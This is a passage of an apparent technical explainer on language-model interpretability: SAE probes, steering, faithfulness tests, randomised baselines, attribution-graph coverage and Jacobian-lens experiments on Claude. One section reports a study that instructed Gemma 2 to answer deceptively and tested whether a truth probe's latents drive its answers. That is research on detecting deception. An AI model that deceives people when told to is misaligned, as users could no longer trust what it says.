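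For each SAE probe, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression. The alternatives were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. In most settings, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation examples and measured its AUC on separate test examples. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, and the difference in AUC measures the benefit of having an SAE available.

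| Setting | What varied | Effect of adding SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any level |
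| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with translated or otherwise altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last two rows compare a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples. The researchers repeated all but the changed-input test on Llama 3.1 8B and again found no overall gain.

A latent can fail when its inputs change. One for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 in French, where it didn't respond to the translated phrase at all. Its automatically generated name, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", didn't indicate that it would fail in French.

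SAE probes appeared to gain an advantage over ordinary probes when the researchers used whole prompts instead of the last token. On 60 of the datasets, they gave the SAE probes each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. The SAE probes beat the ordinary ones, which still used only the last token, 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when both used only the last token. The researchers then added attention-pooled probes on the raw activations and allowed a choice between pooling and the last token for both kinds of probe. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so much of the gain had come from using more of the text.

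The latents did help reveal problems in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-generated text, a latent that responded mainly to full stops distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI text usually ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. Ordinary logistic regression had also learned to respond to punctuation, which the researchers confirmed by running it over a large amount of other text. An SAE can make such a shortcut easier to notice because its latents already come with names and examples.

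### Why other studies favour SAE classifiers

Some studies report that classifiers built on SAE latents do better. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2 2B to build detectors of AI-generated text. They took each latent's highest strength in a document, at four layers, and fitted a logistic regression to these values. The table gives AUCs as percentages. The last two columns are for text from sources outside the training data.

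| Classifier | Familiar text | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fine-tuned as a detector | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| SAE latents from the original Gemma | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| The same, with the SAE trained further on the task's text | 97.8 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| SAE latents from the fine-tuned Gemma | 99.5 | 83.1 | 91.7 |

The SAE classifiers built on the original model did much better than the fine-tuned detector on the unfamiliar COLING text. This doesn't contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because Dugan and colleagues didn't compare the SAE with an attention-pooled probe on the original model's raw activations. The last row suggests that much of the SAE classifiers' advantage came from using the original model, since it disappeared with latents from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may have made the detector rely on features specific to its training text.

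The studies also have different aims. Dugan and colleagues wanted a detector whose decisions a person could check, which they regard as the main benefit of using latents. Using only latents with accurate descriptions, the version with further SAE training still scored 95.3 on COLING and 94.5 on RAID. Someone accused of submitting AI-generated work could see which features of the text counted against them, which a probe on raw activations wouldn't show.

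Gallifant and colleagues found earlier that SAE classifiers beat probes on raw activations, but their probes used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not fully explain the result, because the model, data and choice of latents also differed from those of Kantamneni and colleagues. For a single known concept with labelled examples, a pooled probe on the raw activations is the sensible default. An SAE classifier is worth a small loss of accuracy when people need to inspect the basis for its decisions.

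### New combinations of familiar concepts

A probe can also fail on a text whose concepts all appeared in its training texts, but never in that combination. Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, and the model stores "spider" along $(1, 0)$, "garden" along $(0, 1)$ and "kitchen" along $(-0.8, -0.6)$. Each training text mentions either a spider in a garden or a garden beside a kitchen.

| Text | Activation | Probe score, $3h_1 + h_2 - 1$ |
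|---|---|---|
| Spider and garden (training) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Garden and kitchen (training) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −3 |
| Spider and kitchen (new) | (0.2, −0.6) | −1 |

The probe separates the training examples as widely as possible, but it misses the spider in the kitchen. Another linear probe, $2h_1 - h_2$, would classify all three correctly, but the training data gives no reason to choose it. With many overlapping concepts, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination.

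In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic activations by leaving some combinations of concepts out of training. They compared sparse coding with linear probes and SAEs. Sparse coding runs a new search on each activation for a few directions that add up to it. In the example, if the three directions are known, "spider" and "kitchen" are the only two that can make $(0.2, -0.6)$ with positive strengths.

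With the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on new combinations. With learned directions, its accuracy was 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe with many more concepts. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding barely helped, because many of the directions the SAE had learned were wrong.

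It is unclear how often this happens in real language models. On eight text datasets with Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. But those tests didn't hold out any combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that does. Someone training a probe can run a small version of the test by leaving one combination, such as spiders in kitchens, out of the training examples and checking whether the probe detects it.

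## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A probe could detect spiders in every text without showing why the model answered "eight". A tidy heatmap or a well-named latent can mislead in the same way. A researcher has to run experiments to find out whether an explanation is true of the model. These range from deleting a few words of the prompt to writing new texts meant to show that a concept's name is wrong.

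### Removing the highest-ranked tokens

The cheapest check on a heatmap is to remove tokens in order of relevance and record the output score after each step. With a good ranking, the score falls fast when the most relevant tokens go first and holds up when the least relevant go first. In the two-layer example used to explain LRP, "webs" had a relevance of 8, "legs" 1 and "animal" −3. Setting those tokens to zero one after another changes the logit for "eight" like this:

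| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | All three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 6 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Random (mean of all orders) | 6 | 4 | 2.67 | 0 | 3.17 |
| Least relevant first | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 5.75 |

Random removal lowers the logit too, so a fall proves little until we compare it with the random row. A common score is the average drop over $L$ removals, given here as in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), a study of models that read brain recordings:

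$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{s=1}^{L}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(s)})\big)$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is the input after $s$ removals. The example scores (8 + 7 + 6) / 4 = 5.25, against 2.83 for random removal. In the brain-recording study, Gradient × Input heatmaps averaged over many recordings scored only slightly better than a random order. Another option, used in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), is to subtract the first row's average from the last row's, which gives 5 here and about 0 for a random ranking. This reduces the effect of damage that any removal would do, since both rows include it.

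That damage is the main weakness of the test. A sentence with half its words missing is unlike the model's training data, so the score may fall because the text is broken. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two established remedies. One retrains the model on damaged inputs, though the test then applies to a different model. The other fills the gaps with plausible content. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead leaves the text as it is and stops the model from attending to the token being tested.

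The choice of remedy can reverse the verdict. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the top 20% of tokens, delete or replace the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

In one example, a model gives a one-line film review a positive score of 0.78 and empty text a score of 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which retains 79% of the review's gain over empty text. Repeating the test with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens gives the pair's win rate, which is 92% if the pair beats 46 of them. Replacing the other words with words from other texts, instead of deleting them, lowers retention to 39% and the win rate to 68%. Even 46 wins out of 50 gives a p-value of (1 + 4) / (50 + 1), or about 0.10, so a single text is weak evidence.

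The test covered seven language models and four English tasks. For Llama 3.2, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based heatmaps had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than random. For Qwen 2.5, the two figures were 77.3% and 77.5%, and such agreement is much better evidence than either number alone. In 18 of the 56 combinations tested with deletion, the explanation did worse than random tokens. Most of these were gradient heatmaps that highlighted words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Comparing heatmaps with the words people had marked as important didn't help to spot the bad ones, since the overlap had almost no correlation with win rate.

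Two heatmap methods are comparable only if the test removes the same amount of text for each. Some tests use a token's relevance as its probability of staying in the text, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text and looks better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects this by raising each method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a chosen target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25 keep 52% of tokens on average, and their square roots keep 70%.

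A heatmap that adds up to the model's score, as LRP's is meant to, can still rank the tokens badly. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found only weak correlations, of −0.26 and −0.22, between the error in an attribution's total and its results on deletion and insertion tests. Removal tests can also give conflicting results. You et al. note that CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP when tokens are removed cumulatively, but better matches the effect of removing one token at a time. If two words carry the same information, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot, so a researcher should decide whether the heatmap needs to reflect the effect of removing tokens individually or together.

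### Changing the concept inside the model

An explanation that names a concept can be tested more directly. If a "spider" latent drove the answer, removing it should lower the logit for "eight". Writing the prediction down first is useful because almost any change to an activation has some effect.

When a concept's direction is removed from an activation to test its effect, the control has to change the activation by the same amount. Suppose the concept's direction makes up 20% of the activation's length in a model with 5,120 dimensions. A random direction typically makes up about 1.4%, so removing one is a much smaller edit and will nearly always look harmless. A fair control subtracts a random vector as long as the part removed for the concept.

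Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, judge an edit by its size and by how many latents it changes, since replacing the whole activation would always work. To test the dictionary as a whole, they first give the model only the SAE's reconstruction and check whether that is enough for the task. Then they replace the reconstruction with its average, keeping the reconstruction error. If the model can still do the task, the latents have missed something it uses. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to name the person receiving an object, SAE latents gave less control than a dictionary built from labelled examples.

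### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A probe needs this kind of test most of all, because it is trained on labels and not on the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. They ranked an SAE's latents by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's, and then by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits was to the latent's strength. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

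They then removed equal numbers of latents from three groups and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Latents removed | Five repeats with resampled data | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High on the probe's list only | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 27% comes from removing 54 latents that were high on both lists. The held-out column is a fairer test because the researchers chose those latents using other statements. In that column, the lead over probe-only latents is modest. The random group is an easy control to beat because most latents are inactive on any given token, so removing a random set usually removes almost nothing. Inactive latents probably also explain part of the probe-only group's weakness. When the researchers chose 16 latents by activity as well as alignment, the share of changed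 answers rose from 6.1% to 17.6%.

The direction of the changes raises another doubt. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the latents have a causal role. The latents may well have one, but the same pattern would appear if they simply promoted the word "True", whatever the model had computed about the statement. Asking for "A" or "B", and switching which letter means true, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

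### Steering and its side effects

Steering raises the same worry. To steer with latent $k$, a researcher sets its strength to a chosen value $\alpha$ and leaves everything else alone, including the reconstruction error:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (\alpha - z_k)\,d_k$$

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent that only detects the word "wait". Steering with it can make the model write "wait" more often, which can change the style of the text that follows, even if the latent has nothing to do with reconsidering an answer. The most useful predictions therefore concern words other than the concept's name. If swapping "spider" for "ant" makes the model output "six", that is better evidence than if it outputs "ant".

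Steering can also damage the model. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with three latents that were much more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, adding each at twice its highest observed strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three latents. Adding a reasoning latent shouldn't lower accuracy, but the result doesn't rule out that these latents represent reasoning, because an edit that large may disrupt the model whatever the latent represents.

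AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) takes such damage into account. The model must include a concept while following an unrelated instruction, and a judge model rates the response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any criterion gives zero overall, as happens when a model only repeats "baseball". SAEs did worse than simple baselines on this test, and plain prompting did much better than either SAEs or LoRA fine-tuning.

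Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that poor names and settings caused much of the failure. They named latents of Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one for all. For several sites, the SAE then scored about as well as LoRA. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still scored best, although the paper's subtitle says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

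Some of the gain came from selection, since the chosen latents also steered better than random ones under their old names. The study therefore shows that an SAE contains some latents that do what their names suggest, but not how many. Leaving out the selection step that estimated each latent's effect on the output made little difference. This is more encouraging for SAEs in general, because it means that names based only on when a latent was active were often right about what it did. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering a form of controlled damage and see it as useful in research, not in products.

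### Comparing with a random version of the tool

A tool can pass all these tests for reasons unrelated to what it learned. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. The remedy is to run the same test on a version of the tool that can't have learned the concept, such as a probe trained on shuffled labels or a lens with random directions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for SAEs by training versions with a random part:

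- In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions are random and never change.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder rows are random, so training can adjust only a latent's threshold and direction.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on average, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The third column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, where guessing gives 50%. The last column shows how well edits change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

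| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

Names for soft-frozen latents predicted when those latents were active with an accuracy of about 0.88, compared with about 0.90 for fully trained latents. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match real SAEs and that the usual tests can't show whether an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

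Saying that the random versions "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on picking the best random version for each test. No single random version matched them on every test. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 with one latent, and in 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that starts at $(1, 0)$ can move to $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at $(0, 1)$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen directions can still learn a lot. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 caps the similarity at about 0.31, and the editing score then fell from 0.728 to 0.681. The good names are also less surprising, because a name describes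 when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version trains its encoder as usual. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had names that scored above 0.7.

Despite these objections, accuracy still needs to be compared with a random baseline, since 72.1% is less impressive when random directions reach 69.2%. Korznikov and colleagues considered the defence that latents work in groups, but even with the best five latents, fully trained SAEs were only 3.0% to 7.9% ahead of the best random version. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

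They also tested the SAEs on data with known answers. They made artificial activations by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. It isn't known whether real models pack concepts this densely, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

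An untrained model is another useful control. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran a similar classification test on Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy was 84.6% with SAE latents, 82.7% with the model's own MLP neurons and 79.8% with a transformer whose weights were random. So at most about five points of the SAE's score reflect anything the model had learned.

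### Testing the name on new texts

The most demanding check is to try to prove a latent's name wrong. To test a latent named "spider", a researcher could write one text about an eight-legged animal waiting in its web, without using the word, and another about the card game spider solitaire, then translate both. The "living room" latent that didn't respond to French would have failed the translation test. Automated scores are a poor substitute. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that, in image models, standard measures of SAE interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a score for how well latents' names predict their activity.

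Ma and colleagues applied this kind of check to latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Earlier studies had found such latents by comparing their activity on written-out reasoning and on other text. But reasoning text also contains more phrases like "let's break this down", so the comparison would also select a latent that detects only the phrase. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents with the largest difference in activity and inserted a few of the words that activate each latent most strongly into ordinary web text.

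Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, if we include small effects and take the best result from several ways of inserting the words. In the three main models, 23% to 66% showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. So a sizeable part of each list responded strongly to a handful of words with no reasoning around them.

Latents that didn't respond were put through a harder test, in which Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected, then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that shouldn't. It had up to ten rounds per latent. A text without reasoning was evidence against calling the latent a reasoning latent if it raised activity above half the highest level seen on reasoning text. A paraphrase was evidence against it if activity stayed below 5% of that level. None of the 248 latents tested qualified as a genuine reasoning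 latent.

Sparsity may encourage this outcome. Suppose a model represents reasoning with a cue such as "wait" at strength 3 along one direction, plus the content of the reasoning at strength 0.3 along each of 100 other directions. Both parts have the same squared length, 9. Even with a perfect dictionary, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$ lowers every strength by 0.5 and sets anything below 0.5 to zero, which reduces the cue to 2.5 and removes the content entirely.

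The score of 0 out of 248 may partly reflect the difficulty of the test, since few latents of any kind might pass when a model is given ten rounds to defeat them. Running the same procedure on a latent with a well-established meaning would show how much of the failure is specific to reasoning. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which is short for an argument. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by differences in activity. They leave open the possibility that a model represents reasoning across many latents at once, which testing one latent at a time would miss.

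## How much each explanation covers and how often it is right

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still leave out most of what drove the output. Researchers don't have a full list of what causes a real model's output, so they estimate coverage differently for each method, giving percentages of different quantities.

| Method | What the percentage measures | What 100% means |
|---|---|---|
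| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Variance rebuilt | The active latents add up exactly to the activation |
| SAE | Output quality kept | The model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the activation |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Share of the score assigned | The tokens' relevance adds up to the score |
| Attribution graph | Share of influence through named nodes | No influence passes through error nodes |
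| Token readout | Share of known intermediates recovered | Every concept the researchers expected is in the list |

### Why the figures don't share a scale

The share of variance an SAE explains depends on how many latents can be active. Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B explained 72% with 40 active latents, and Korznikov and colleagues' explained 85.2% with 160, though the two may also have differed in other settings. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 70% to 80% on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. A single dominant direction in the activations can inflate explained variance, as Delisle and Tan found for Qwen-2.5-7B.

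To measure output quality, a researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction and checks how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{recon}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $CE$ is the prediction loss with the activation set to zero, reconstructed or left alone. Suppose these losses are 10, 3.35 and 3. The SAE then recovers 6.65 / 7 = 95% of the loss. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.35, which means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 30% lower than it does with the original activation. The percentage is high mainly because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much.

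Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is designed to distribute the whole logit over the input tokens, apart from what biases and the softmax absorb. This coverage doesn't show that the explanation is correct, because a rule that assigned the entire logit to the first token of every prompt would also cover 100% of it.

An attribution graph also accounts for everything in a trivial sense. Shi and colleagues explain that it reproduces the model exactly on its own prompt because the error nodes contain whatever the transcoders missed. Two scores measure how much of the influence comes through named nodes instead. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct incoming influence that comes from named nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels along paths with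 no error nodes.

Small gaps at each step compound along a path. If named nodes supply 90% of the influence at every step, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the influence along a five-step path avoids error nodes entirely. Published scores show a similar gap. The best transcoders in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 90.2% for completeness but 61.7% for replacement, and *CLT-Forge* reports about 95% and 80%. Quoting only the completeness score makes a graph look much more thorough than it is.

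The scores also depend on which latents count as named. When a user selects a smaller graph on Neuronpedia, the scores count only the latents that the user has grouped into concepts, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Ungrouped latents count as missing, so these scores aren't comparable with those for a full graph.

Improving one measure can make another worse. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that how well transcoders rebuild each layer's output can differ from how well the model works with all of them in place. Lindsey and colleagues found a related trade-off when they trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's predictions. The divergence from the original predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the unexplained variance barely changed, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

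None of these scores measures how often a graph gives a satisfactory account of a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs from several groups were generally sensible, with some parts missing or uninterpretable, but that "in many cases" error nodes blocked the important paths. A success rate on a random sample of prompts would be more useful than an average score, because a graph with 80% of the influence named is little help if the step someone wants to understand lies in the other 20%.

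The percentage for token readouts covers only prompts where researchers already know the hidden step and that step has a one-token name. A readout could recover every such step and still miss most of what the model represents.

### Equal errors can preserve different concepts

Two explanations from the same method can have the same percentage but miss different information. In the SAE example worked by hand, the activation was $(3, 2, 0.5)$ and the SAE lost the whole "web" component, for a squared error of 0.25. Another SAE might keep all three concepts but always set "spider" 0.5 too low, which would also give a squared error of 0.25. A probe trained on the second SAE's reconstructions could still detect all three concepts, while no probe could detect "web" from the first SAE's reconstructions.

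Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two reconstructions can differ in this way even when they have the same error and the same number of active latents. The paper measures what a reconstruction preserves by fitting linear readouts to the original activations and to the reconstructions, then comparing their predictions. The readouts use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. In a simplified setting where a reconstruction can keep only a limited number of directions, the two costs of dropping a direction are

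$$\text{reconstruction cost} = v, \qquad \text{readout cost} = \left(\frac{v}{v + c}\right)^2$$

where $v$ is the direction's total squared strength in the data and $c$ depends on the penalty. With $c = 1$, dropping a direction with $v = 100$ adds 100 to the reconstruction error, and dropping one with $v = 4$ adds only 4. The readout costs are 0.98 and 0.64. Ordinary training therefore treats the first loss as 25 times as bad, although for someone who wants to read concepts from the activations it is only about 1.5 times as bad.

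The stronger direction still ranks first on both measures, so this change alone wouldn't preserve the weaker one. But the order reverses if a researcher declares that readouts along the weaker direction matter more than 1.5 times as much as those along the stronger one. In tests on synthetic data, declaring which group of readouts to protect reduced the damage to them by a median of 25.3%, with no visible increase in reconstruction error.

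Deshpande then trained BatchTopK SAEs for GPT-2 small with an added loss term that penalised damage to readouts, without favouring any particular readouts. Across three pairs of SAEs, this reduced the damage by 10.6% to 11.4% and left reconstruction error almost unchanged. The new SAEs preserved 67% to 69% of random readouts noticeably better, but always did worse on some others.

The improvement also didn't carry over fully to the model's own behaviour. On ordinary text, the model's predictions from the new reconstructions were on average about as good as before, but they were worse on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object. This is because Deshpande fits a new readout to each reconstruction, while the model's later layers stay fixed and can't adapt. In a test on a Pythia model, the new training also didn't improve probes that use only a few latents. A concept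 can therefore be preserved through compression without becoming easier to find among the latents.

### About 25 words and a tenth of the variance

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) provides a more extreme case, in which a small share of the variance has a large effect. The J-space is the set of positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations lies in this set. They added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction one at a time until the next one helped less than a random direction would. They typically added almost none in the first third of the model and about 25 in the middle layers. Together, these vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of random directions did.

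Several vectors can reflect a single idea, so the number of vectors isn't the number of separate ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which words ranked among the lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared when all the middle layers were combined, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, almost the whole list appeared after the first few words, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model was apparently representing the category, which the lens could show only as many animal names.

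*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports much lower capacity figures for three small open models, at 2.4, 1.8 and 0.7 words, and compares them with the 25 on Claude. The comparison is loose, since 25 is a number of vectors and the word lists gave about six. The smallest of the three models had the highest figure, so model size doesn't explain the differences. The paper concludes that the figures describe what the lens can detect rather than what the models hold in memory. The lens can't distinguish a concept the model has lost from one it holds but isn't using.

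### Swapping the small part and the large part

To test whether this small share matters, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into two parts. They asked the model to tell them about the concept, took the activation just before its answer and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. The J-space part was the best reconstruction of this vector from 16 J-lens vectors, and it typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

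Next, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped either the J-space part of the representation of its choice or the remainder for the same part of another item's representation. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part and in 5% when they swapped the remainder. When they swapped plain J-lens vectors, it did so in 88%.

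When they repeated the swap of the remainder while holding the relevant J-lens strengths at their original values, the success rate fell to zero. The remainder's small effect therefore depended on later layers using it to write the new concept into the J-space.

Two features of this test favour the J-space. The J-lens finds directions by their effect on the words a model produces, and the test measures whether the model produces a word. The researchers also made every change the same size. A J-space part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter ($\sqrt{0.065}$) of the vector's length, so equal sizes make it nearly four times too large relative to the remainder. The result shows that the J-space part has far more effect for its size, but not how the two parts compare at their natural sizes.

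A second experiment tested concepts that the model uses but doesn't output. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for the unstated intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it, without using the J-lens. They then split that direction into a part made of 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
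|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens strengths held fixed | 6% |

The remainder, which is most of the activation, does much better here than on the naming task, so it is relevant. But most of its effect disappears when the J-space is held fixed. This kind of reasoning seems to pass through the J-space even when the information starts elsewhere.

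### How a small part can matter so much

Variance measures how large a component is, but the component's effect on the output also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Suppose an activation has one part of length 10 and another, at right angles, of length 2.6. The smaller part has 6.3% of the squared length. If the output moves by 0.1 for each unit of the larger part and by 3 for each unit of the smaller one, they contribute 1 and 7.8, so the smaller part supplies 89% of the total.

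In Claude's middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that are especially good at copying J-lens vectors from one token to another.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that the lens has no built-in preference for large or small components. It favours a direction $v$ when the following product is large:

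$$\lVert J v \rVert = \rho_c(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;a(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final layer, $\rho_\tau$ is how consistent the effect is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ is how consistent it is across texts. None of these depends on how strongly the direction is usually active, so a direction that the lens ranks highly can explain anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variance.

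A direction can also account for a lot of variance but have little effect on predictions. When Delisle and Tan removed the contributions of GPT-2's 50 top-ranked latents one at a time, prediction loss increased by a total of 4.83. Removing only the parts of those contributions along the direction with the most variance increased it by a total of 0.06.

### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token over a range of layers. They spared vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its ability to say a word. They compared light, medium and heavy versions on 14 tasks, with each version covering a different range of layers.

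| Effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-step questions, translation, sonnets |
| Depended on how the model answered | School maths problems, which held up much better with written working than with a direct answer |

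(The maths problems count as two tasks, one for each way of answering.)

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model remained fluent, and its predictions at most positions in ordinary text changed much less than on those questions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, while routine processing happens outside it. The maths result supports this, because a model that writes down an intermediate result no longer needs to hold it internally.

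However, in all five unaffected tasks the model chooses from a few options or copies words from the prompt, while in the seven that failed it has to produce words of its own. Trivia and multiple-choice questions both require factual knowledge, but only trivia failed. Some of the damage may therefore affect the model's ability to find the right words rather than its reasoning. Asking the same two-step questions with and without answer choices would help separate these explanations.

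Other experiments used the same text with different instructions, which partly avoids this problem. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in both cases. A correct reading of what the model represents can thus explain one output correctly but not another.

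The opposite error occurred when the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how many characters a line had. Replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines. The J-space therefore explained almost nothing about the model's decision to break a line.

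### Following one calculation

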